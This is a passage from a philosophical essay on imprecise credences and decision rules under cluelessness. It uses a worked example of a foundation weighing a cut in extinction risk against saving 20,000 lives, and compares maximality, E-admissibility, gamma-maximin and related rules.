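DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that intuitive comparisons of this kind can't account for everything relevant precisely enough to be trusted. Forecasters succeed in areas where people and institutions behave in fairly familiar ways. In less familiar areas, even skilled forecasters can give probabilities that differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate, as they do about the risks from AI. He allows that an intuition is evidence, but argues that it has to be weighed with all the other evidence, and we don't know how to do that.

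Suppose two people at the foundation study all the available evidence about the future. One settles on a credence of 0.48 that it will be good and the other on 0.52, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning. The first values the cut in extinction risk at about minus 400 million lives and the second at about plus 400 million. If the foundation tells them to go with their best guess, a difference that neither can justify will decide how it spends 100 million dollars. DiGiovanni takes this as a reason to keep both numbers.

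Much smaller questions can raise the same doubt. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems hard to defend. Elga himself believes that credences should be precise, because of an argument about bets. The paper also cites Carr's 2020 argument that a precise credence is permissible even when the evidence is imprecise.

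One can defend a precise credence by treating the range as uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports. If the foundation thinks the evidence is equally likely to support 0.4 or 0.7, it can average them and adopt 0.55. But then it needs a reason for thinking these equally likely. Odds of three to one in favour of 0.4 would give 0.475 and reverse the verdict, so the foundation has only replaced an arbitrary choice of credence with an arbitrary choice of odds.

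An argument from accuracy further supports the precise view but doesn't establish it. In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield ask whether someone who cares only about accuracy can rationally change between a range and a single number without new evidence. They judge a belief state by the guesses it permits. If your credence in a claim runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and you must choose between the claim and its denial, you may guess either. Narrowing the range to 0.55 permits you to guess only the claim, which you were already free to do. Widening 0.55 into that range also permits you to guess the denial, which you considered less likely to be true. They conclude that arbitrarily widening a credence is always irrational, but arbitrarily narrowing one can be rational.

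Builes and colleagues use a character named Delia to show why the ban on widening matters. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets, but she would enjoy believing in it. If she could widen her credence to the whole range from 0 to 1 and then narrow it to 0.9, she would have talked herself into the belief without learning anything. The ban prevents this by ruling out the first step.

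The foundation therefore can't replace a well-supported credence with a range just because it dislikes the verdict. If it already has a range of 0.4 to 0.7, it may narrow this to one number without violating the requirements of accuracy. But it may choose 0.48 as well as 0.52, so this doesn't help it decide what to do with the money.

### Whether the ends are arbitrary too

An obvious objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number, the best guess, with two. Why should the foundation's credences range from 0.4 to 0.7 rather than from 0.38 to 0.74?

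DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of the range are arbitrary but distinguishes between two sources of arbitrariness. Our standards for good reasoning are vague, so any exact description of what they allow will draw a sharp line where there isn't one. A precise credence is arbitrary in this way and also because it picks one number from those the standards leave open. Mogensen mentions that probability functions could belong to the representor to different degrees, which would make the ends less sharp. For example, 0.5 might belong fully, 0.4 partly and 0.2 hardly at all.

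How much the vagueness of the range's ends matters depends on where the break-even point lies. Here it is 0.5, so if the foundation moved the lower end of its range from 0.4 to 0.38 or 0.45, the range would still contain credences at which the cut is good and credences at which it is bad. The foundation can establish this by finding one acceptable credence on each side of 0.5, without knowing exactly where the range ends.

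The verdict is much more sensitive to small changes in the range when one end lies close to the break-even point. Suppose the foundation can't decide whether 0.4 to 0.7 or 0.51 to 0.7 better describes its credence. The cut beats saving 20,000 people at every credence in the second range but not in the first. Lewis objects that we see only dimly what our own representors contain, yet a verdict can depend on whether we include one rather extreme function. He admits that a precise credence can also be sensitive to small changes, but he thinks the problem is much less severe in that case, because an extreme possibility with a low weight changes an average only slightly.

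The arbitrariness objection is therefore stronger against precise guesses near the break-even point of 0.5, and against ranges that extend only slightly past it. It is fairly weak against a range whose ends are far from 0.5 on opposite sides.

### Methods for setting the ends

The philosopher Roger White formulated the most ambitious rule, the Chance Grounding Thesis, in 2010. As Mogensen reports it, your credence in a claim should cover every objective chance your evidence doesn't rule out. If you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, your credence in heads should run from 0.3 to 0.6. If you know nothing about the coin's bias, it should run from 0 to 1.

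For the long-term future, this rule would probably give a range close to 0 to 1, because little that we know rules out even extreme chances of a good or bad outcome. The cut in extinction risk in the running case would then be worth anything from minus 10 billion to plus 10 billion lives.

James Joyce, another philosopher, found a counterexample to the rule in 2011. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn and tosses it. The coin has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias except that for every coin in the urn with a given chance of landing grey, there is another with the same chance of landing black. For example, a coin with a 0.9 chance of landing grey is paired with one that has a 0.1 chance. The two are equally likely to be drawn and their average chance is 0.5, as it is for every other pair. Your credence in grey should therefore be exactly one half, even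 though the evidence doesn't rule out any chance of grey.

Joyce's case shows that knowledge of a symmetry can justify a precise credence where the chances themselves are unknown. Kruus's argument for a credence of 50 per cent in a good future would need similar knowledge that every possible utopia is paired with an equally likely dystopia. We know how Joyce's urn was filled, but we know nothing comparable about possible futures. So the counterexample defeats White's rule but doesn't show where the foundation's own range should end, and Joyce offered no specific replacement for the rule.

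Another approach uses the comparisons people are willing to make. Builes and colleagues think a representor should contain all and only the probability functions that agree with all of a person's judgments about which claims are more likely than others. The foundation could imagine an urn of 100 balls and ask whether it is more confident in a good future than in drawing a black ball. If it says yes when 40 or fewer of the balls are black, says no when 70 or more are, and has no view in between, its credence runs from about 0.4 to about 0.7.

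This is an easy way to turn a vague feeling into a range, but it measures the foundation's state of mind and can't show that the evidence supports it. Given the same evidence, a cheerful board might still say yes at 60 black balls and a gloomy one might already say no at 45.

Mogensen's argument about charities requires a donor's credences to be spread widely enough that some of them favour the less conventional charity. He says he can't prove that a rational donor's credences must be spread this widely. There is no workable general theory of how imprecise credences should respond to evidence, and even if there were, we might not be able to apply it, because people don't always know what their evidence is. He relies largely on an intuition, which he considers strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who reject it. Anyone who claims that credences about whether the future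 is good must fall on both sides of one half also lacks a proof and has to rely largely on intuition.

### A range calculated from cases

When the evidence consists of similar cases, a formula can set the ends. The imprecise beta model, which the statistician Peter Walley developed, works as if each probability function starts with a number of imaginary cases. Call that number s, and let t be the share of them that a function treats as good. After n real cases, of which k are good, the function gives the next case a probability of being good of

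(k + st)/(n + s).

The representor contains a function for every value of t between 0 and 1. The most pessimistic function counts all the imaginary cases as bad and the most optimistic counts them all as good, so the range runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

A common choice is s = 2. With 7 good cases in 10, the lower end is 7/12, or 0.58, and the upper end is 9/12, or 0.75. With no cases, the range is 0 to 1. The width after n cases is s/(n + s), so it falls from 1 to about 0.17 after ten cases and to about 0.02 after a hundred.

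To use the model here, the foundation would need cases that resemble the long-term future. Suppose it lists ten major changes in how people lived, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and judges whether each left sentient beings better off. The results in the running case would be as follows.

| Good cases | Credence in a good future | Value of the cut, in lives |
|---|---|---|
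| 7 in 10 | 0.58 to 0.75 | +1.7 billion to +5 billion |
| 6 in 10 | 0.50 to 0.67 | +8,000 to +3.3 billion |
| 5 in 10 | 0.42 to 0.58 | −1.7 billion to +1.7 billion |
| None observed | 0 to 1 | −10 billion to +10 billion |

If seven cases count as good, reducing the risk is better than saving 20,000 people at every credence in the range. With six, it is still better than doing nothing at every credence, but saving people now is better at the lower end. With five, reducing the risk is better than doing nothing at some credences and worse at others. The result could therefore depend on whether the foundation counts the Industrial Revolution as good, since it enriched billions of people but also made factory farming possible. The formula doesn't determine how to classify such a case, and also assumes that the next million years are like another case drawn from the same distribution as the past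 ten thousand.

The number of imaginary cases is a convention too. With s = 1, seven good cases in ten give 0.64 to 0.73. The choice matters even more when s is large:

| Imaginary cases | Range after 7 good cases in 10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.23 to 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.003 to 0.999 |
| No upper limit | 0 to 1 |

Ten real cases barely move a function with 2,000 imaginary ones. If the representor includes functions with no upper limit on the number of imaginary cases, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many real cases come in, because there are always some functions that the evidence so far has barely moved. Philosophers call this belief inertia. In Lewis's example, someone tossing a coin of unknown bias starts with every possible credence in heads, and every possible way of updating it, and has the same range after any number of tosses.

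But the reason for starting with a range of 0 to 1 also seems to be a reason for including the stubborn functions. If nothing in the evidence rules out a credence of 0.01, it is unclear what would rule out holding it stubbornly. An evaluator who wants to learn has to exclude some functions in advance, as Walley's model does by fixing s. To do that, the evaluator must judge which starting points are reasonable, which is the kind of judgment the range of 0 to 1 was meant to avoid.

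Belief inertia is a worse problem for questions about the future than for coins, since the evidence is scarce and indirect. Lewis imagines several studies, then a systematic review, all finding that saving lives with malaria nets increases the population. A credence function that is moderately slow to respond to evidence could still give that claim a probability below one half, because even systematic reviews are sometimes wrong. Evidence on whether a larger population makes the far future better will be much weaker. Lewis takes this as a reason to reject imprecise credences, but it seems a better reason to reject the widest ones. An evaluator who starts with moderate functions can still learn, but has to defend the cutoff for which functions count as moderate.

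### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Besides uncertainty about possibilities that someone has described, the evaluator faces unawareness, which means that many relevant possibilities have not occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni argues that this makes ordinary expected value a poor guide for people who want to do good impartially, since they can't give a probability or a value to something they haven't conceived of. He proposes replacing it with an "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is an interval.

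He thinks the interval is wide for two main reasons. One is that we understand very little about what would shape a distant civilisation. Eating a sandwich involves unknown possibilities too, but we know enough about food, and have eaten enough sandwiches, to ignore them. The other is the record of people who tried to think about the very long run. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, imagine people in the Middle Ages who want to benefit the distant future. They would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Recent efforts have run into similar surprises. Teaching people that farmed animals are intelligent seems likely to reduce suffering, but it may lead them to replace a few large animals with many small ones.

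A simple calculation shows how unawareness could widen the foundation's range. (It is an illustration and not DiGiovanni's own model.) Let u be the credence that something nobody has yet thought of will settle the sign of the future. If the known considerations support a range from a to b, and the unknown ones could support any credence from 0 to 1, the overall range is

(1 − u)a to (1 − u)b + u.

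If u is 0.2, the range of 0.58 to 0.75 from seven good cases in ten widens to 0.47 to 0.80, which now includes one half. Any u above one in seven has this effect. Given how differently a medieval thinker would have described the future, one in seven doesn't seem high.

The natural objection is that unknown possibilities should be treated like the stories about the old lady. If we know nothing about a possibility, we have no more reason to expect it to be good than bad, so its contribution should be one half. The range in the example then becomes 0.57 to 0.70 and stays on the favourable side. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of these effects doesn't make them precisely symmetrical. As we discover new considerations, we learn something about the undiscovered ones. If the last ten discoveries had all made the future look worse, it would be odd to treat the eleventh as an even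 bet. This is a fair argument against automatically assigning one half, but it doesn't show that the credence should range from 0 to 1.

An optimist can also argue that the unknown possibilities favour a good future, because people will notice some of them as they arise and try to steer them towards what they want. This gives good outcomes an advantage even when nobody can describe them in advance. How large the advantage is depends on whose interests those people care about, so the disagreements about factory farming and digital minds matter here too.

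Some of the evidence for deep unawareness concerns the effects of projects more than the value of the future. The example about farmed animals shows that a well-meant campaign can backfire. In the running case, the foundation knows that its project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million and has no other effects, so the only unawareness left is about whether the future will be good or bad. Evaluators of real projects face both kinds of unawareness, so they have more reason for doubt.

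The dispute makes little difference to the foundation. If u is 0.2, its range of 0.4 to 0.7 becomes 0.32 to 0.76 on the pessimistic treatment of unawareness, or 0.42 to 0.66 if the unknown possibilities count as even bets, and both ranges contain the break-even point. Unawareness matters more to an evaluator whose known evidence all falls on one side of that point, because that evaluator could otherwise have valued the cut without choosing a decision rule for imprecise credences.

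## Choosing a decision rule

With a single credence, the foundation would calculate the expected value of each option and choose the option with the higher one. With its range of 0.4 to 0.7, saving lives still has an expected value of exactly 20,000 lives, but the expected value of cutting extinction risk ranges from −1,999,992,000 to +4,000,008,000 lives. The foundation therefore needs a decision rule, which determines which options are permissible, given their expected values on every function in the representor.

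Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses one numerical example to show how several well-known rules differ. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has higher expected value on every function in the representor, and that all three reduce to ordinary expected value when the representor contains only one function. If the foundation's range ran from 0.6 to 0.7, the cut would be worth at least 2 billion lives and all three rules would require it. The choice of rule matters because the actual range extends to both sides of 0.5000006, the credence at which the cut is worth exactly 20,000 lives.

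### Rules that leave the choice open

Maximality permits an option unless a single alternative has higher expected value on every probability function. Saving 20,000 people is better than the cut in extinction risk if the credence that the future is good is 0.4, and worse if it is 0.7. Neither option is better on every function, so maximality permits both.

E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function. Saving lives does at 0.4 and the cut does at 0.7, so this rule also permits both. The two rules can disagree only when there are three or more options, because with two, an option that doesn't lose on every function must at least tie on one.

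The two main papers on the subject use "liberal" for different rules. Greaves calls maximality the "liberal criterion", while Mogensen uses "liberal rule" for E-admissibility.

Greaves discusses two further criteria. The restrictive one permits an act only if no other act has higher expected value on any credence function in the range. Cutting extinction risk fails this test at a credence of 0.4, and saving lives fails it at 0.7, so neither is permissible, even though the foundation has to do one of them.

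Her supervaluational criterion is based on a theory of vague language. On that theory, a sentence such as "he is tall" is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making "tall" precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Similarly, an act is determinately permissible if no other act does better on any function, and determinately impermissible if some other act does better on each function. Otherwise, its permissibility is indeterminate. (As printed, the first clause of her definition repeats the liberal criterion, but her discussion only makes sense on this reading.) For the foundation, the permissibility of each option is indeterminate.

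### Rules that pick an option

Other rules reduce each option's range of expected values to a single score. Gamma-maximin uses the lowest value in the range. The cut in extinction risk then scores about minus 2 billion and saving lives scores 20,000, so the foundation must save lives. Gamma-maximax uses the highest value and requires the foundation to choose the cut.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is a compromise between these two. It gives the best case a weight α, somewhere between 0 and 1, and gives the worst case the rest. The cut then scores

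4,000,008,000α − 1,999,992,000(1 − α),

which is more than 20,000 if α is greater than 0.333335. So the foundation should choose the cut if it gives the best case slightly more than a third of the weight. With α at one half, the score is the midpoint of the range, about 1 billion lives.

Minimax regret picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a given function is how far its expected value falls short of the best available. The cut's greatest regret is 2,000,012,000 lives, at a credence of 0.4. The greatest regret from saving lives is 3,999,988,000, at 0.7, so the rule picks the cut.

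The table gives all the verdicts. The last column replaces the 20,000 lives with a guaranteed benefit and shows how large that benefit must be to become the only permissible choice.

| Rule | Verdict in the running case | Benefit that would have to come first, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either option is permissible | Above 4 billion |
| E-admissibility | Either option is permissible | Above 4 billion |
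| Restrictive criterion | Neither option is permissible | Above 4 billion |
| Supervaluational criterion | Indeterminate for each option | Above 4 billion |
| Gamma-maximin | Save lives | Above −2 billion |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.2 on the best case | Save lives | Above −0.8 billion |
| Midpoint (Hurwicz, weight of 0.5) | Cut the risk | Above 1 billion |
| Minimax regret | Cut the risk | Above 1 billion |
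| Gamma-maximax | Cut the risk | Above 4 billion |

Each of the last five rules values the cut as if there were a single credence that the future is good. That credence is 0.4 under gamma-maximin, 0.7 under gamma-maximax, and 0.55 under both the midpoint rule and minimax regret. In general, a Hurwicz weight of α is equivalent here to a credence of 0.4 + 0.3α, because the value of the cut rises linearly with the credence while the value of the alternative stays the same. If the foundation rejected 0.55 as an arbitrary estimate, it can't defend the midpoint rule by claiming that the evidence supports that figure. It could still adopt the rule as a policy, on the ground that it has to spend the money somehow.

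The first four rules set no such threshold. Under maximality, the foundation may choose either option whether the alternative saves one person, 20,000 or 3 billion.

The midpoint rule also depends heavily on where the range ends. If the foundation's credence ran from 0.4 to 0.61, the midpoint of the cut's value would be about plus 100 million lives. If it ran from 0.4 to 0.59, the midpoint would be about minus 100 million, and the rule would require saving lives instead. Nobody can defend the ends of the range that precisely, and maximality doesn't require it.

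### The case for maximality

Mogensen favours maximality mainly because it requires a preference only when the agent's beliefs support one. If one option is better according to every function, a rational agent should surely prefer it. If it is better according to some functions but not others, her beliefs don't settle which option is better. A rule that picks one anyway makes her prefer an option that is no better according to some reasonable way of making her beliefs precise. Gamma-maximin, for example, requires the foundation to prefer saving lives even though this option is about 4 billion lives worse at a credence of 0.7.

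Maximality also doesn't treat the two options as equal. On Mogensen's version, an agent is indifferent between two options only if their expected values match on every probability function. In the running case, the foundation has no preference between the options but isn't indifferent either.

He finds further support in an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You first choose between winning $100 if the ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. You then choose between winning $100 if a second draw is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people choose red the first time and "black or yellow" the second. Both times, they pick the bet with known odds, 30 in 90 and then 60 in 90.

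No single probability function supports preferring both the red bet to the black bet and the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". Let b be the probability of drawing black. The red bet is better than the black bet only if b is less than one third. The bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability two thirds and the bet on "red or yellow" with probability 1 − b, so "black or yellow" is better only if b is more than one third. Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility rules out this usual pair of preferences, while maximality allows it. If it is reasonable to prefer known odds, this counts in favour of maximality.

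Maximality's advantage over E-admissibility is fairly small. The two rules agree whenever there are only two options, so E-admissibility also permits either bet when we consider each choice separately. It excludes the usual choices only if we require a single probability function to strictly support both preferences. Maximality permits the usual choices but would equally permit the opposite ones, so it doesn't explain why people make them. Gamma-maximin does explain them, because it favors the option with the highest minimum expected value. That minimum is about $33 for the red bet and $0 for the black bet in the first choice, and about $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow" in the second.

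But gamma-maximin has serious problems too. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it. In the running case, if the only alternative to the cut were certain to kill a billion people, gamma-maximin would require choosing that alternative, because minus 1 billion is better than the cut's worst case of minus 2 billion.

Gamma-maximin's verdicts can also depend on whether we count differences from doing nothing, as we have so far, or the total expected value of the world under each option. If the foundation compares totals, the worst case is a credence of 0.4, at which survival has negative expected value. An act that raised the risk of extinction by one in a million would make this worst case almost 2 billion lives better, so gamma-maximin would rank it above doing nothing. Counted as a difference from doing nothing, the same act is worth between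 minus 4 billion and plus 2 billion lives, so gamma-maximin would rank it below doing nothing.

Gamma-maximin has another problem, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. If you would prefer an option whether you learned that a claim was true or that it was false, it seems that you should prefer it already. Gamma-maximin violates this principle. Suppose your credence that the friend's restaurant survives runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and someone about to toss a fair coin offers you a ticket. It pays £10 if the coin lands heads and the restaurant survives, or if the coin lands tails and the restaurant closes. Whatever the restaurant's chances, the ticket has a probability of one half of paying out, so its expected value is £5, and gamma-maximin ranks it above £4.50 in cash. Once you have seen the coin land, on either side, the ticket becomes a bet on the restaurant. Its lowest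 expected value is then £4, so gamma-maximin ranks the cash above it. Maximality also ranks the ticket above the cash before the toss, but afterwards it permits either choice.

Mogensen admits that maximality has drawbacks too, especially in sequences of choices. But he knows of no better rule overall and thinks we can't rule maximality out, so he concludes that we should avoid drawing any conclusion that conflicts with it.

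That last step lets a single plausible decision rule block any stronger conclusion, much as maximality lets a single probability function do so. If every plausible rule could block conclusions this way, we couldn't even conclude that the foundation may do either, because gamma-maximin and minimax regret both imply otherwise. So Mogensen needs to claim that no other rule is better overall, not just that maximality is plausible. That stronger claim is reasonable but open to dispute.

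### A wish or a malaria net

Mogensen's best-known use of maximality concerns two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. One wish let a five-year-old who had finished treatment for leukaemia spend a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for mosquito nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. At these prices, three wishes cost about as much as saving five children's lives.

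If these were the only effects, nobody who wanted to do the most good would fund the wishes. Mogensen's argument that such a person need not prefer the nets has four steps:

1. On any reasonable probability function, the difference in expected value between the two donations comes almost entirely from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is incomplete and points in different directions.
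3. The representor should therefore be spread widely enough to include some function on which the wishes have higher expected value.
4. Under maximality, the donor then doesn't have to prefer the nets.

By the same reasoning, the donor doesn't have to prefer the wishes.

Most of the evidence is for the second step and, as in Greaves's version of the example, much of it concerns population. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children now reduces the later population. Many studies find that falling birth rates offset the lives saved, but others find only a partial offset. A larger population would put more strain on the natural world. It would also contain more inventors, and historical data link larger populations with faster technical progress. Controlling malaria may speed up economic growth, though studies disagree about this too. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the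 risk of extinction.

If human survival is worth 10¹⁶ lives, as on Bostrom's lower estimate, then saving five lives is worth as much as reducing extinction risk by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Any function on which the nets raise the risk by more than that, compared with the wishes, ranks the wishes higher. It is hard to see what evidence could exclude every such function.

The third step is the weakest. Evidence that fails to rule out a harmful effect doesn't necessarily require us to keep a function on which the harm outweighs all the benefits. The nets might also lower the risk in some ways, and such a function has to give more weight to the ways they might raise it. Mogensen acknowledges that he relies on intuition for this step.

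The running case needs less support, because its only open question is whether survival is good. It also involves billions of lives, whereas funding the nets could turn out worse than funding the wishes because of a change in risk too small to measure. Someone who finds the charity example far-fetched could therefore still accept that maximality leaves the foundation free to choose.

### Why Greaves prefers indeterminacy

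Greaves compares the rules by asking whether they explain how cluelessness feels. People who want to do good with their money often find these choices deeply uncomfortable. Some give much less than they otherwise would, or nothing, because they aren't confident that their donations help.

Having to choose arbitrarily doesn't explain the discomfort. Buridan's ass stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either one. Most people in that position would take one without discomfort. Under the liberal criterion (maximality), all the options in a case of cluelessness are likewise permissible, so the foundation's position seems no worse than the ass's.

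She thinks the restrictive criterion does no better. If neither option is permissible, the foundation faces a dilemma. Familiar moral dilemmas are painful because every option involves something terrible, such as killing one innocent person or letting several die. Funding the project or saving 20,000 people needn't involve anything terrible. And if both options are equally forbidden and nothing else favors either one, the foundation may as well pick at random, as Buridan's ass should.

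The supervaluational criterion seems more promising to her. The foundation has to choose an option, but it is indeterminate whether its choice is permissible. On every function except the one at the break-even credence, one option is required and the other is forbidden. Which option is required depends on the function, so the foundation can't reassure itself that both have the same status.

A supporter of maximality could explain the discomfort differently. The ass knows that the two piles are equally good, while the foundation knows that a better understanding of the evidence might show that one of its options is far worse. Maximality is compatible with this difference, since two options can both be permissible without being equally good, but it doesn't forbid any option because of it.

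Greaves also doubts whether the discomfort is a good guide. Her three conditions for complex cluelessness apply to many ordinary decisions, such as which degree or job to take and whether to have children or give up caffeine. Someone who froze at every such decision would seem to have a psychological problem, and most people learn to live with some arbitrariness. So perhaps people who freeze over charitable donations are also overreacting. Or perhaps the three conditions miss whatever makes those donations so troubling, in which case the right explanation may have nothing to do with imprecise credences.

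Self-interested choices raise a similar issue, since the long-run effects of an ordinary decision on one's own life are also hard to predict. In the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, one participant thinks we can accept this without counterintuitive results, because we have a separate, common-sense justification for not wandering blindly into a road.

These everyday cases weaken Greaves's argument for the supervaluational criterion because they show that people can face unresolved reasons without much distress, though they don't show that the reasons favour one side. Someone who calmly accepts a job after an inconclusive list of pros and cons may still have had no more reason to accept it than to refuse. Neither the supervaluational criterion nor maximality picks an option, so in practice the foundation is in much the same position under both. They differ in whether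 the foundation can be sure that its choice is permissible.

### When one function blocks a ranking

The main objection to maximality is that a single function can block a preference that all the others support. Suppose the foundation's credence in a good future ran from 0.5000005 to 0.9. At the lower end the cut is worth 18,000 lives, 2,000 fewer than the alternative. At the upper end it is worth 8 billion. The cut beats the alternative at every credence in the range except a tiny part at the bottom, where it falls short by at most a tenth. Maximality still permits the foundation to save the 20,000 instead.

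A tiny piece of evidence can then change what maximality requires. If the lower end moved up by two parts in ten million, to 0.5000007, the cut would be worth at least 22,000 lives and maximality would require it. All the evidence for credences between 0.6 and 0.9 could not make the cut required.

Magnus Vinding raises objections of this kind in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place in an essay competition that Aldred and Tremlett describe in *Results* (2026). He thinks preferences between acts should come in degrees. One formula that he suggests takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. In the example with a lower end of 0.5000005, this favours the cut to a degree of almost 1, the maximum. In the running case the calculation is

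(1,000,008,000 − 20,000)/3,000,000,000 ≈ 0.33,

so it favours the cut, but much less strongly.

The formula also makes the exact ends of the range matter less. With a range of 0.4 to 0.61, it favours the cut in extinction risk to a degree of about 0.05, and with 0.4 to 0.59, it favours saving lives to about the same degree. That seems a more sensible response to a small change than a complete reversal. But the foundation still has to decide what to do with the money, and if it follows the formula, the same small change will reverse its decision.

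Mogensen, one of the judges, replied that maximality is meant to answer the yes-or-no question of whether one act should be weakly preferred to another. It is unclear how the answer could come in degrees unless truth does. Another judge, Jesse Clifton, thought that in practice the boundaries of our representors are too fuzzy for us to say even that one option is preferable to some degree. Both replies appear in Aldred and Tremlett. Clifton also objects that Vinding's formula can give a different result when we add the same background value to both options.

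Suppose, for example, that project X is worth 6, 0 and 0 billion lives on three functions, while project Y is worth 2 billion on each. The midpoints are 3 and 2, so the formula favours X. Suppose also that life on another planet, which neither project affects, is worth −3, 0 and +3 billion on the three functions. Including it changes X's totals to 3, 0 and 3, with a midpoint of 1.5, and Y's to −1, 2 and 5, with a midpoint of 2. The formula now favours Y, although the difference between the projects is the same as before on every function.

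Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only the differences between options. X's greatest regret is 2 billion and Y's is 4 billion, with or without the other planet. Clifton says he would look to a rule like this if he developed the idea further. However, comparing options in pairs this way can lead to cycles when there are more than two.

The veto objection is strong in general but weaker in the running case, where the functions that rank the cut below the alternative cover every credence from 0.4 to 0.5. On some of them, the cut is about 2 billion lives worse than the alternative. Someone could accept that a single extreme function shouldn't block a ranking and still think that this much disagreement should.

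### Weighting the functions

The veto objection suggests that some credence functions should count for more than others. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 better than one of 0.4, a rule that treats them alike ignores relevant evidence. The simplest remedy is to weight each function by how well the evidence supports it.

Numerical weights would let us average the functions into a single credence. If the representor contained only the functions at 0.4 and 0.7, for example, the cut would be better once the function at 0.7 had slightly more than a third of the weight. The Hurwicz rule has the same threshold because it also takes a weighted average of these two endpoints.

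Critics reply that this restores the precision we had rejected, since exact weights are as hard to justify as an exact credence. A supporter of precise credences would take the lack of a satisfactory rule for using ranges as a reason to give them up, but that lack doesn't show that the evidence supports a more precise credence.

Counting functions without weighing them has a similar difficulty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust satisficing, a norm from policy analysis that we should look for options that do well enough across a wide range of plausible scenarios. It also considers motivations for the norm from voting theory, and in the foundation's case we could count each function as one vote. The cut seems to win easily, because it is the better option on two thirds of the range from 0.4 to 0.7.

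But that share depends on how we measure the range. We could equally describe the credences as odds of a good future against a bad one, which run from 0.67 to 2.33. The cut is better wherever the odds are above about 1, which is 80 per cent of this range. If a rule required the cut to be better across three quarters of the range, the cut would therefore fail when we measure in credences and pass when we measure in odds, although the functions are the same. To choose between the measures, the foundation would have to decide how much each part of the range should count, which is a way of assigning weights. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related worry that robust satisficing may seem plausible only because it implicitly relies on the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

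Weights needn't be exact, though. The foundation might judge only that credences between 0.52 and 0.62 are better supported than the rest of its range, and decide to consult those first. Reducing extinction risk is better than saving lives on all of them, so the foundation could choose without any averaging. The evidence can support one function better than another without ruling the second out, so it seems too quick to object that less plausible functions shouldn't be in the representor at all.

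The core of better-supported functions needs its own defence, however, because it now determines the verdict. If the core ran from 0.48 to 0.62, its functions would give different verdicts and the foundation would be undecided again. A range of weights needs a defence for the same reason. In the example with two functions, giving the one at 0.7 between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight produces average credences from 0.52 to 0.58, all of which favour the cut. Lowering the first figure to 30 per cent produces averages from 0.49 to 0.58, not all of which do. Weights can therefore help the foundation if it has some reason to trust its pessimistic functions less. If it only dislikes being undecided, it has no basis for choosing 40 per cent over 30.

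## Adding other options and combining them

So far the foundation has had to choose between cutting extinction risk and saving 20,000 people with its 100 million dollars. Real funders have more options, and they can divide their money. Either fact can change what the foundation may do, even if its credence in a good future still runs from 0.4 to 0.7.

### A third project

Suppose the foundation finds a project that tries to make the worst futures less bad. It might lobby for strict international limits on creating digital minds. If the future would otherwise hold huge numbers of suffering programs, the limits prevent some of that suffering. If it would otherwise go well, they mostly prevent happiness. So the project does best where survival does worst. Let it be worth plus 1 billion lives at a credence of 0.4 and minus 1 billion at 0.7, and let its value, like that of the cut, change at a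 steady rate in between. (These figures are stipulations that keep the arithmetic simple.)

In billions of lives, the three options compare as follows:

| Credence in a good future | Cut extinction risk | Work against the worst futures | Save 20,000 lives now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2 | +1 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | about 0 | +0.33 | about 0 |
| 0.5125 | +0.25 | +0.25 | about 0 |
| 0.55 | +1 | 0 | about 0 |
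| 0.7 | +4 | −1 | about 0 |

Cutting extinction risk does better than saving lives at every credence above roughly 0.5, and the work against the worst futures does better than saving lives at every credence below roughly 0.55. Since these ranges overlap, saving lives is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility forbids it. But maximality permits it, because neither of the other projects beats it across the whole range of credences. Cutting extinction risk does worse than saving lives at 0.4, and the work against the worst futures does worse at 0.7. When the foundation could choose only between cutting extinction risk and saving lives, both rules permitted either one.

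A supporter of E-admissibility can argue that saving lives is a mistake whichever precise credence the foundation adopts, and that the mistake loses at least 250 million lives. A supporter of maximality can reply that the foundation can't name the project it should have funded instead, because the better project depends on the credence. Mogensen sees a drawback in E-admissibility, which permits saving lives when only one of the other projects is available but forbids it when both are. Its verdicts therefore can't come from a fixed set of preferences between pairs of options.

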